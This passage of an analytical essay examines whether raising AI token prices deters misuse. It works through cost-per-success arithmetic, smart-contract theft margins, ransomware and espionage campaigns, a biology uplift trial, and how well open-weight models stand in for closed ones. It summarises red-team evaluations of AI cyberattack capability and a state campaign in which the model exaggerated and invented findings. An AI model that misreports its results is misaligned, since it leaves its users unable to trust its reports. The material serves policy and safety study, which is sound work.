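| Cost per success | $50 | $25 |
| Tokens per success | 5,000,000 | 1,250,000 |

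The price per token has doubled, but the cost per success has halved. If users were buying 100 successes a month, and their demand for successes has a constant elasticity of −1.5, they will now buy 283. Their monthly token use falls from 500 million to 354 million, and the lab's revenue rises from $5,000 to $7,071.

The lab's accounts would show a doubled price, 29% fewer tokens and 41% more revenue. The lab would conclude that demand is inelastic under the revenue rule and that use has fallen. But if the successes were break-ins, there would be nearly three times as many of them. Even a lab that counted misuse tokens perfectly would see misuse volume fall by 29%.

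This reversal can happen only if the model changes along with the price. If the model stays the same, raising the price won't lower the cost per success. Doubling the price can at most double that cost, because a user can always carry on as before. The increase may be smaller, since the user can cache more text, wait for the cheaper batch service or choose a lower effort setting.

Among real models, a higher token price can go with either a lower or a higher cost per success. Erol and colleagues calculated the cost of a correct answer, assuming the user hires a human expert for any problem where that is cheaper. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest, the cost was $2.85 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, a lightweight model that cost far less per token. For two-digit addition, a correct answer cost about 350 times as much with o1 as with GPT-4o mini.

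Moon ran newer models on the 2026 AIME problems. A correct answer cost 2.5 cents with GPT-5.6 Terra and 21.6 cents with Claude Fable 5, nearly nine times as much, although Fable 5's token prices were only three to four times Terra's. Fable 5 got all 30 problems right and Terra got 28. Fable 5's extra tokens added little accuracy because Terra could already solve nearly every problem. On a task that Fable 5 could do and Terra couldn't, Fable 5 would cost less per correct answer.

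Success also depends on how long the user lets a model work. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take on average 40 million tokens on the smaller budget and 167 million on the larger, so many short attempts look cheaper than a few long ones.

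But that conclusion relies on the average. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, and repeating short attempts might never solve them. A lab that wants to know what an attack costs needs the figure for that kind of attack.

### The GPT-5.5 price rise

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at twice the token price of GPT-5.4, charging $5 per million input tokens instead of $2.50 and $30 per million output tokens instead of $15. In *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, Summerville (2026) used OpenRouter's request logs to measure what customers actually paid. The analysis compared April 21–23 with April 25–28 for users who switched their main model from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 after the launch.

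| Prompt length in tokens | Change in median answer length | Cost per million tokens, GPT-5.4 | Cost per million tokens, GPT-5.5 | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | $4.89 | $9.37 | +92% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +52% | $2.25 | $3.81 | +69% |
| 10,000–25,000 | −32% | $1.42 | $2.15 | +51% |
| 25,000–50,000 | −19% | $1.02 | $1.65 | +62% |
| 50,000–128,000 | −28% | $0.74 | $1.10 | +49% |
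| Over 128,000 | −34% | $0.71 | $1.31 | +85% |

Average costs rose by only 49% to 92% when the listed price doubled. Summerville attributes this smaller rise to GPT-5.5's shorter answers to long prompts, but they can explain only a small part of the gap. For a 50,000-token prompt, a GPT-5.4 request cost about 3.7 cents, and its median answer of 188 tokens accounted for 0.3 cents of that. Making the answer 28% shorter would reduce the cost by about 2%. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the cost rose by only 69% even though the answers got longer.

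Caching is a more likely explanation. The long prompts cost well under GPT-5.4's listed input rate, so most of their text must have been cached or discounted in some other way. A slightly larger cached share in the second period would have lowered the average. The average could also have fallen, with little change in the median, if a few extremely long answers became much shorter.

These are costs per million tokens, so they don't show how much customers' total bills rose or what a finished task cost. If GPT-5.5 needed fewer requests to finish a task, the cost of the task rose by less than the cost per token. The cost per success stayed the same only if GPT-5.5 produced between 1.49 and 1.92 times as many successes per token as GPT-5.4. The sample also leaves out customers who saw the new price and stayed with the old model, whose reaction matters most for estimating an elasticity.

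### The $12,500 attack

The best-known price for an AI cyberattack comes from Drew Breunig's April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. AISI had tested several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it thought would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Breunig put the cost at $12,500 per attempt and $125,000 for all ten, which would make the cost per success about $42,000.

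*Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) traces the $12,500 figure to AISI's allowance of 100 million tokens per attempt, all priced at Mythos Preview's output rate of $125 per million. The input rate was $25 per million, so even if every token had been fresh input, the bill would have been $2,500.

Nearly all the tokens in a long attack are likely to be cached input, because an agent rereads the whole record of its work at every step. Suppose an attack takes 300 steps and each adds 2,200 tokens, half of them written by the model. The model reads 2,200 tokens at the first step, 4,400 at the second and 660,000 at the last, for a total of about 99 million. Only 660,000 of those tokens are new, including 330,000 of output. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal input rate, as it does on most of Anthropic's models, the whole attack would cost about $300, most of it for rereading.

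Crosley got a similar figure by starting from AISI's cost of about $85 for a run of Claude Opus 4.6 and multiplying it by five, the ratio of the two models' token prices. That gives $425 per attempt, or about $1,400 per success if 3 in 10 attempts succeed. This estimate is rough because Opus 4.6 never finished the attack and AISI has not published the cost of a run that finished it.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If a run still cost $425, the cost per success had halved to about $700 within a month, with no change in the price of a token.

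### Defenders buy tokens too

Breunig used the estimate to make a broader argument. AISI had found that the best models kept making progress as their budgets grew, up to 100 million tokens. Breunig argued that if more tokens always turn up more flaws, defenders must spend more tokens finding them than attackers will spend exploiting them. He compared this to proof of work in cryptocurrencies, where success depends on how much computing a participant pays for. The argument doesn't depend on the $12,500 figure, because a lower token price reduces costs for both sides.

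For the same reason, a uniform price rise also makes defence more expensive. At price P, an attacker with A dollars can buy A/P tokens and a defender with D dollars can buy D/P. Doubling P halves both quantities and leaves their ratio unchanged. In Breunig's race, the defender gains nothing and can afford to check only half as much code. If only the attacker can avoid the higher price, the defender falls behind.

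The effect of the tax depends on who pays it. Crosley reports that AISI used less than £1,000 of tokens to search its own research platform for weaknesses, and that the scarce resource was experienced engineers who could pick out the reports that mattered. A company with a security team could probably absorb a doubled token price, but volunteers who maintain widely used free software might not be able to. Breunig does expect the companies that rely on such software to pay for some of the checking.

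The race between attackers and defenders may also be less even than Breunig describes. Once a defender finds and fixes a flaw, no later attacker can use it, so if a system has a limited number of serious flaws, defenders could eventually get ahead without outspending attackers. That would make early, cheap access to tokens more valuable to defenders, and a price rise during that period more harmful to security.

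### What pricing theory says about revenue

In *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin study how a lab should charge for tokens when it can't see what customers use them for. In their model, each customer has many tasks of different value, and each extra token improves a task by less than the one before. The most efficient price is the marginal cost, which is what the lab spends to process one more token. A single seller maximizing profit would instead offer a menu of contracts, each with an upfront fee and a price per token, and the price per token would be lower for customers with greater demand. In one worked example, a customer with fairly low demand pays four times the marginal cost per token, while the customer with the highest demand pays the marginal cost per token and a larger upfront fee.

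A later paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), derives a slightly different arrangement, in which customers commit to a budget and spend it on tokens priced at marginal cost. Both arrangements are more like subscriptions with allowances than like the API, where TSE notes that labs charge developers the same rate however many tokens they use. TSE takes this linear pricing as a sign that labs are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, but competition between labs could also produce it.

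If demand were inelastic, a lab could increase its profit by raising its price, because it would collect more revenue while processing fewer tokens. A lab that has already maximised its profit from a single token price must therefore face elastic demand, so any further rise would reduce its revenue. If a lab is pricing for growth instead, nobody can infer from its price whether demand is elastic or inelastic.

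The theory also makes a prediction about misuse, though Bergemann and colleagues don't discuss it. In their main example, x input tokens and y output tokens spent on a task of value w are worth w x^α y^β to the customer. When both token prices rise in the same proportion, a customer who pays by the token and maximises value minus cost changes the tokens spent on each task with an elasticity of

−1/(1 − α − β)

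The exponents are positive and add up to less than one, so demand is always elastic. With α and β both at a quarter, the elasticity is −2. The elasticity doesn't depend on the value w, so a price rise cuts use by the same percentage for every task, harmful or harmless. If that were true, a lab could infer the percentage change in misuse from the change in its total volume.

The result comes from assuming that all tasks turn tokens into value in the same way and that even a few tokens are worth something. A network attack that produces nothing until the last step succeeds does not fit these assumptions. An attacker who can no longer afford enough tokens for a complete attempt may stop, while one who still can has no reason to buy 10% fewer. Bergemann and colleagues suggest extending the model to let tasks differ in how they use tokens.

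Fixed budgets also make it hard to infer elasticity from revenue. If a customer has committed to spend B dollars and spends all of it, it buys B/P tokens at price P. Doubling the price halves the tokens and leaves revenue unchanged, so the customer appears to have an elasticity of exactly −1. That figure reflects only the contract and can change completely when the contract comes up for renewal.

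Companies without such contracts can behave similarly. Constellation Research's *Enterprises need better AI value metrics and vendors need better pricing models* quotes Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, as saying that the company's AI spending stayed broadly stable while more of its staff used AI. Uber had set better defaults, moved some tasks to cheaper or open-weight models and shown employees what they were spending. These changes lowered its cost per token over several months.

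## Attackers who count their costs and attackers who do not

A company like Uber benefits from AI in many ways and can argue about what each benefit is worth. Someone who uses a model only to steal money just has to check whether the theft brings in more than the tokens cost. This thief should respond to the API price more than any other misuser.

### A theft with a 6% margin

In a project for MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers) and Anthropic's Fellows programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how small the margin can be by studying smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The code is public and runs without human approval, so a flaw can let a stranger withdraw other people's money. Researchers can put a dollar figure on the flaw by carrying out the theft on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

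The team began with the 9.4 million contracts that developers put on one blockchain between April and October 2025. It kept the 2,849 that issued a standard type of digital token, had public source code, had traded in September and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. None had a known flaw. GPT-5 examined each contract once, which cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws, which together would have let a thief take $3,694.

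The flaws were worth $3,694 and cost $3,476 to find, leaving a profit of $218. A price rise of a little over 6% would have erased it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found flaws worth the same amount but cost more to run, so it may already have been operating at a loss. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker independently used one of the two flaws to take about $1,000.

That is the best case for price as a safety measure, but the 6% depends on the date of the scan. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 in October and would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to steal. At June's values, a thief using the same number of tokens could have paid almost six times as much for each and still broken even.

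The figure also assumes that the thief scans every contract on the list. Xiao and colleagues found that the money a thief can take through a flaw depends mainly on how much the contract holds, not on how complicated its code is. Anyone can look up a contract's holdings before using any tokens. After a price rise, a thief could skip the contracts that hold the least and perhaps still profit from the rest.

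### Why the margin will grow

Xiao and colleagues give two reasons to expect the cost of finding a flaw to fall. The first is better filtering. Only two of the 2,849 runs found a flaw, so nearly all the money went on runs that found nothing. If the thief could have ruled out half the contracts in advance without missing either flaw, the token price could have more than doubled before the profit disappeared.

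The second is that newer models use fewer tokens. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit (a working attack on a flaw) fell by 70.2%, so the same money bought about 3.4 times as many exploits. If the GPT-5 scan had used 70.2% fewer tokens, it would have cost $1,036, and the price would have had to rise more than 3.5-fold to erase the profit. This estimate may overstate the thief's savings, because the 70.2% describes successful runs, while almost all of the scan's cost came from failed ones, and a better model might search a contract with no flaw for longer before giving up.

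The amount a model can steal has grown as well. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts whose exploits became public after January 1, 2026. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next best model, and the total for recent models was doubling every 0.7 months. To offset that growth through price alone, a lab would have to double its price every three weeks. But thieves had already robbed all 12 contracts in real life, so the test leaves out the cost of searching through secure contracts to find vulnerable ones.

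A higher price also discourages people who look for flaws in order to fix them. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, simulated attackers and defenders, assuming that one contract in a thousand has a serious flaw. Attackers broke even on flaws worth $6,000, while defenders needed flaws worth $60,000, presumably because their reward is only a fraction of the money they protect. If tokens were the only cost, doubling their price would raise these thresholds to $12,000 and $120,000. Defenders would then stop looking for flaws worth between $60,000 and $120,000, while attackers would keep looking for them.

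### Which targets a price rise protects

A small model can illustrate what happens when attackers choose their targets by value, though nobody has measured its parameters for AI misuse. The idea behind it is older than language models. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains why most internet users escape attacks that take effort for each victim. Wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so an attacker using these methods does best to ignore almost everyone.

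Suppose that scanning any target costs c. A target's expected value is the chance of finding a flaw multiplied by the money the flaw would yield, and the attacker scans the target only if that value is greater than c. Suppose also that target values follow a power law, so that the number of targets worth more than v is Kv^(−a), where K is a constant and a is greater than 1. Then

targets scanned = K c^(−a)

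attackers' API spending = c × K c^(−a) = K c^(1−a)

value at risk = [a/(a − 1)] K c^(1−a)

The last line is the total expected value of the targets worth more than c. If tokens are the only cost of a scan, doubling the API price doubles c.

| Exponent a | Change in targets scanned | Change in value at risk | Change in attackers' API spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −56% | −13% | −13% |
| 1.5 | −65% | −29% | −29% |
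| 2 | −75% | −50% | −50% |
| 3 | −88% | −75% | −75% |

At an exponent of 1.5, doubling the price protects about 65% of the targets but only 29% of the value at risk, because the attacker drops the targets worth between c and 2c and keeps all the more valuable ones.

Each scan uses the same number of tokens, so misuse volume also falls by 65%. A lab that counted misuse tokens perfectly would therefore overestimate the reduction in losses by more than a factor of two. Attackers' spending would be a better guide, because in this model it falls by the same percentage as the value at risk. But that spending is a tiny part of the lab's total revenue, and the lab can't tell it apart from the rest.

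The assumption of a constant cost fits some of the evidence. *EvoPoC* (2026), which tested an automated system on contracts with known flaws, recorded an exploit worth $2.5 million that took an average of 136,400 tokens and another worth $200 that took 187,200. The values of exploits are certainly very uneven. In the benchmark that Xiao and colleagues built from past thefts, two of the 19 flaws that models exploited after their training data ended accounted for 92% of the money. Gervais and Zhou's system exploited 26 contracts, and one of them accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million total, also 92%.

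If target values followed an exact power law with a of about 1.04, the top two of 19 targets would hold 92% of the value. Doubling the price would then remove about half the targets but only 3% of the value at risk. An exponent estimated from 19 flaws is unreliable, especially when the sample comes from a catalogue of thefts that someone thought worth recording. But the estimate suggests that the top rows of the table are closer to the truth than the bottom ones.

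The model also applies when attack costs fall. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that attackers have neglected programs with only a few hundred users because the expected profit was too small, and that language models could make these programs worth attacking by reducing the cost. With a at 1.5, a 70.2% fall in c would multiply the number of targets by six and the value at risk by 1.8. A price rise would reverse some of that increase. This would protect owners of small programs, so a lab that counted victims instead of dollars would judge price rises more effective than the value column suggests.

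### The API's share of the full price

Tokens were the only cost in the smart-contract scan. Most attackers have other costs, including labour, equipment, delay and the risk of arrest. The full price of an attempt is the API bill plus these other costs.

Call the API bill for one attempt B and the full price F, with every cost expressed in money. If the API price rises by 1% and nothing else changes, B rises by 1% and F rises by B/F percent. If the number of attempts has an elasticity of e_full with respect to the full price, its elasticity with respect to the API price is

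e_API = (B/F) × e_full

The elasticity of demand with respect to the API price equals the elasticity with respect to the full price multiplied by the API's share of the full price. Similarly, when wages are a small part of production costs, a wage rise has less effect on those costs and therefore on employers' demand for labour.

The next table doubles the API price for attackers who all have a full-price elasticity of −2.

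| API bill as a share of full price | Rise in full price | Change in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −75% |
| 10% | 10% | −17% |
| 1% | 1% | −2% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | −0.4% |

An attacker in the bottom row may be very sensitive to overall cost and still barely respond to the API price. Even with a full-price elasticity of −10, doubling the API price would cut attempts by only 2%. To halve attempts at an elasticity of −2, the full price would have to rise by 41%, which means multiplying the API price by about 208. Input tokens that now cost $8 per million would cost about $1,660, and the lab would lose most of its ordinary customers long before the price got that high.

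Professional criminals probably fall somewhere in the middle of the table. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ransomware group of ten people who launch 200 attacks a year. About 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success brings in an average of $165,000, for a total of $2.1 million a year. If each attack used $425 of tokens, Crosley's rough estimate for one attempt at the simulated attack on a corporate network, the group's API bill would be $85,000 a year. The paper also values each member's time at $30,000 a year and puts the ransomware supplier's share at a fifth of the ransoms. With those figures, tokens would make up about a tenth of the group's costs.

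Doubling the price would then cut the group's attacks by about 17% at an elasticity of −2. The true effect could be smaller, because the average attack brings in $10,560 of ransom once failures are included, and another $425 of tokens would make only the least promising attacks unprofitable. The paper also puts the damage from each successful attack at $800,000, nearly five times the ransom, so attacks that are barely worth launching can still be very costly to the victims.

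The formula gives only rough estimates. Transport planners have long combined fares, travel time and inconvenience into one "generalised cost" and used it in the same way to work out how passengers respond to each part. Wardman and Toner (2020) tested this approach and found that a wrong value for travellers' time leads to wrong elasticities for the components. Their data also did not support the variation in elasticities that the method implies, and they suggested that it might be time to abandon it. A hacker's fear of prison is surely harder to value in dollars than a commuter's half-hour. The formula can distinguish a share of 100% from a share of 0.2%, but it isn't precise enough to predict whether attempts will fall by 2% or 4%.

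### A state espionage campaign

Higher prices are less likely to deter espionage, because the attacker wants particular information and can't switch to a target that is cheaper to attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

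The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of human attention. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

Anthropic called the group "well-resourced" but did not publish its token use or spending. At $425 per target, 30 targets would cost $12,750, or about five months' pay for a Russian cyber professional at the $30,000 a year the ransomware model assumes. The real bill could easily have been several times higher or lower. But even if it was ten times higher, it seems unlikely that a government would have given up on the secrets of 30 important organisations because token prices doubled.

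This is an inference about motives, since nobody has observed how the group reacts to a price change. A more recent case, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, gives a better idea of how such attackers use tokens. The group had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, when one did, keep modifying the malware until it went undetected. An attacker who works this way buys however many tokens the result takes. If the price doubles, the attacker pays twice as much for the same number of tokens, at least until the money runs out.

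As models take over work from people, API prices may matter more to such groups, but the fall in labour costs could add far more attempts than a price rise would remove. Suppose a campaign costs $100,000, including $1,000 for tokens, and better models then cut the other costs from $99,000 to $19,000. The API's share of the full price rises from 1% to 5%. At an elasticity of −2, doubling the API price would now remove 9% of attempts instead of 2%. But the 80% fall in the full price would already have multiplied attempts by 25, so about 23 times the original number would remain. Anthropic has already seen models begin to replace this labour, with individual criminals and activists running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

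Defences that rely on raising an attacker's costs have the same limit. *Security Without Detection* (2025) proposes protecting small internet-connected devices by making attackers do expensive computation for each attempt at access. Under its most pessimistic assumptions, an attacker still pays more than 100 times what the defender does, which should deter anyone whose target is worth less than $10,000. The paper excludes from that claim states, whose extra costs are close to zero, and anyone who can succeed in a single attempt.

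### Novices in a biology laboratory

For biological weapons, there is better evidence on how many tokens people use than on what they would pay. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests turned off.

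Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The people with AI also got further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

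Total use per person ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, cost $8 per million output tokens in mid-2025, according to Gervais and Zhou. The heaviest user's tokens would have cost about $11 at that rate, or $112 at $80 per million, the highest price on their list. An API customer could pay several times more if the 1.4 million doesn't count the old messages that the model rereads at every turn.

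The other costs were much larger. A participant who attended every session spent 156 hours in the laboratory. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $3,120, and $11 of tokens would add less than 0.4% to it. The trial provided the laboratory and materials, so the share would be smaller for someone who had to pay for them. A real attacker would also risk infection and prison. A reasonable guess at the API's share of the full price of an attempt like this is 0.2%, which may be too high.

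Participants paid nothing for their tokens, so the trial can't show how they would have responded to a price. It does show that people with free access may use very little. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between tokens per session and success in the cell culture task, the only one with enough successes to analyse, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate link. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

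The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts writing a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one if they used leading models rather than only the internet. A protocol is fairly short, so a user can get this kind of help with very few tokens. Current models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, and as models become more useful, anyone with a fixed goal is likely to care less about such a small bill.

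### When one success is enough

The damage from many kinds of theft grows roughly in proportion to the number of thefts. But a completed biological weapon, or the theft of a state's most valuable secrets, could do most of its damage the first time. The relevant measure in these cases is the chance of at least one success, which can change very differently from the volume of misuse.

The number of attempts can be a poor guide to risk because real attackers differ enormously in skill. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, halving the number of attempts would roughly halve the risk. But suppose one capable group has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and 99 amateurs each have a one-in-a-million chance. A price rise that discourages 90 of the amateurs cuts attempts by 90%, but lowers the chance of a disaster only from 5.009% to 5.001%. Stopping the capable group instead would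 lower that chance to about 0.01%, even though attempts would fall by only 1%.

The numbers are invented, but the attackers most likely to stay after a price rise are those with money and a firm purpose, who are often also capable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model of attacks on systems that many financial AI agents share. Such systems are well defended, so higher costs send attackers who want a profit towards easier targets. The worst losses come from attackers such as states, which are "nearly cost-insensitive", so higher costs do not reduce that part of the risk.

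Even within a single attack, damage can be far from proportional to token use. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), another test on smart contracts, agents typically made many model calls without earning anything, then took nearly all the money within a few calls of understanding a flaw. A price rise that made an attacker stop just before those few calls would prevent the entire loss, but stopping just after them would only reduce token use.

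Counts of attackers' techniques have the same weakness. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor indicator of skill. The Chinese espionage group used 30, a number comparable to that of many attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk, but Anthropic gave the group its maximum risk score of 100.

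Token counts are an even cruder measure. The heaviest user in the biology trial consumed 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks. For a lab that sells a trillion tokens a month, that would be about one in every 700,000 tokens sold in a single month.

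## When a cheaper model can be downloaded

A misuser who no longer wants to pay a lab's price may be able to switch to another model that does the same job. If that model is open-weight, nobody can raise its price or withdraw it. How much harm a price rise prevents therefore depends on how good the alternatives are and what they cost. Government researchers have measured both for cyberattacks.

### AISI's comparison

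In July 2026 the UK's AISI tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each with older closed models that performed about as well, and defines the lag as the time between their release dates.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need: 18 suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 needed one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier.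 V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and ended level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they lost track of a long plan.

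AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It trusted the results from the network attacks less than those from the narrow tasks, because it had fewer network attacks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

### What the alternatives cost

AISI also worked out what each model cost at its developer's advertised prices. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

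| Pair | Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Cost per reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| First | GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Second | Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

On these tasks, GLM-5.2 cost 40% as much as Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost about 2% as much as Opus 4.5. But tasks that two models never fail are probably the easier ones. None of the four models finished the network attack, so V4-Pro's $1.19 did not pay for a successful attack.

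When an open-weight model can do a job, that model's cost per success limits how much a lab can raise an attacker's costs. If Anthropic doubled the price of Opus 4.6, a task that cost $15.17 would cost $30.34, but an attacker could switch to GLM-5.2 and pay $6.12. An attacker who switched would still pay $6.12 if Anthropic raised the price tenfold.

The limit can be fairly high for harder jobs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. If a closed model could do the same for $200, its price could rise fivefold before the open model became cheaper.

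### How much misuse a price rise prevents

Economists who study mergers ask how many of the customers that one company loses would go to the other. They call this share the diversion ratio. Here the diversion ratio, d, is the share of use lost by one model that moves to other models instead of stopping. The substitute may also be worse at the job, so let r be its success rate divided by that of the model the user left. Then

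misuse prevented = misuse lost by the lab × (1 − d r)

Suppose a price rise reduces attack runs on the lab's model by 100. Twenty of those runs never happen, and the other 80 move to the downloadable model (d = 0.8). That model succeeds 90% as often (r = 0.9), so the 80 runs do as much harm as 72 of the original runs. The price rise therefore reduces harm by the equivalent of 28 runs, not 100.

If the substitute can't carry out the attack, r is zero and all 100 lost runs count as prevented, even if every user tries it. If every user switches and the substitute is just as good, the price rise prevents none of those runs.

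The formula assumes that each diverted run becomes one run on the substitute, but an attacker with a fixed budget could afford more. At AISI's prices, the money for one Opus run buys 1.85 runs on GLM-5.2, so the 80 diverted runs could become 148. At an r of 0.9, those would be equivalent to 133 of the original runs, and misuse would rise by 33 runs instead of falling by 28. This requires that the attackers overlooked a better deal until the price rise made them look for one. That is possible, since Uber moved some of its work to open-weight models only when it began to watch its AI spending.

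Nobody has published a diversion ratio for misuse, so the 0.8 in the example is only an illustration. During the GPT-5.6 discounts, other companies' models lost market share equal to about three quarters of what the discounted models gained, but that figure describes ordinary customers responding to a price cut. Testers can at least estimate r by giving the same attack to both models.

### When a large fall in volume means little

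Good substitutes make demand for a lab's model more elastic, but they also reduce the safety benefit of each lost user, because dangerous users can switch to another model. A lab that judges price rises by how far its own volume falls can therefore mistake a less effective price rise for a more effective one.

Suppose that a 10% price rise would stop 5 of 100 misuse runs if no other model could do the job, and that attackers would pay the higher price for the other 95. Now suppose that anyone can download a model that succeeds 90% as often. Three of the 5 runs that would have stopped move to that model, and so do 15 of the 95 that the attackers would have paid for.

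| | No substitute | Good substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Runs lost by the lab | 5 | 20 |
| Runs that move to the other model | 0 | 18 |
| Diversion ratio | 0 | 0.9 |
| Misuse prevented, in original runs | 5 | 3.8 |
| Change in revenue, if all customers respond this way | +4.5% | −12% |

With a good substitute available, the lab loses four times as many runs and prevents less misuse. Of the 3.8 prevented, 1.5 comes from attackers who would have paid but now use a slightly worse model, and that part will disappear once the open model catches up. Under the revenue rule, demand is inelastic without the substitute and elastic with it, so the lab gives up 12% of its revenue for the smaller benefit.

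Demand can also be elastic because customers give up rather than switch to a cheaper model. The smart-contract thief with a 6% profit margin would respond strongly to a price rise, and would have to stop if no cheaper model were available. The lab's revenue falls in the same way whether such a customer gives up or downloads GLM-5.2.

### Before the substitute arrives

A new capability has no free substitute until an open-weight model matches it. During those months r is low, so nearly every misuse run the lab loses is prevented. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

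A lab that wanted to use price for safety would therefore charge most when a model is new and cut the price as open models caught up. Google did the reverse with Gemini 4, selling it at half price for an introductory period. But attackers who have no alternative may pay a high launch price anyway, as most of them do in the first column of the table.

The lag has stayed short as the models have improved. Later in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the 32-step attack in one of ten runs, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Moonshot later released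 the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average.

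The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A US official had accused Moonshot of training the model on Claude's output. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so that output would have contained little hacking for Kimi K3 to learn from. If this is right, a lab can slow the development of substitutes for its own model by restricting what that model outputs.

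But a developer can also teach these skills directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes how Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety controls, and it acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were released.

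In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a 2026 study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. According to Crosley's summary, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same Chrome benchmark, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

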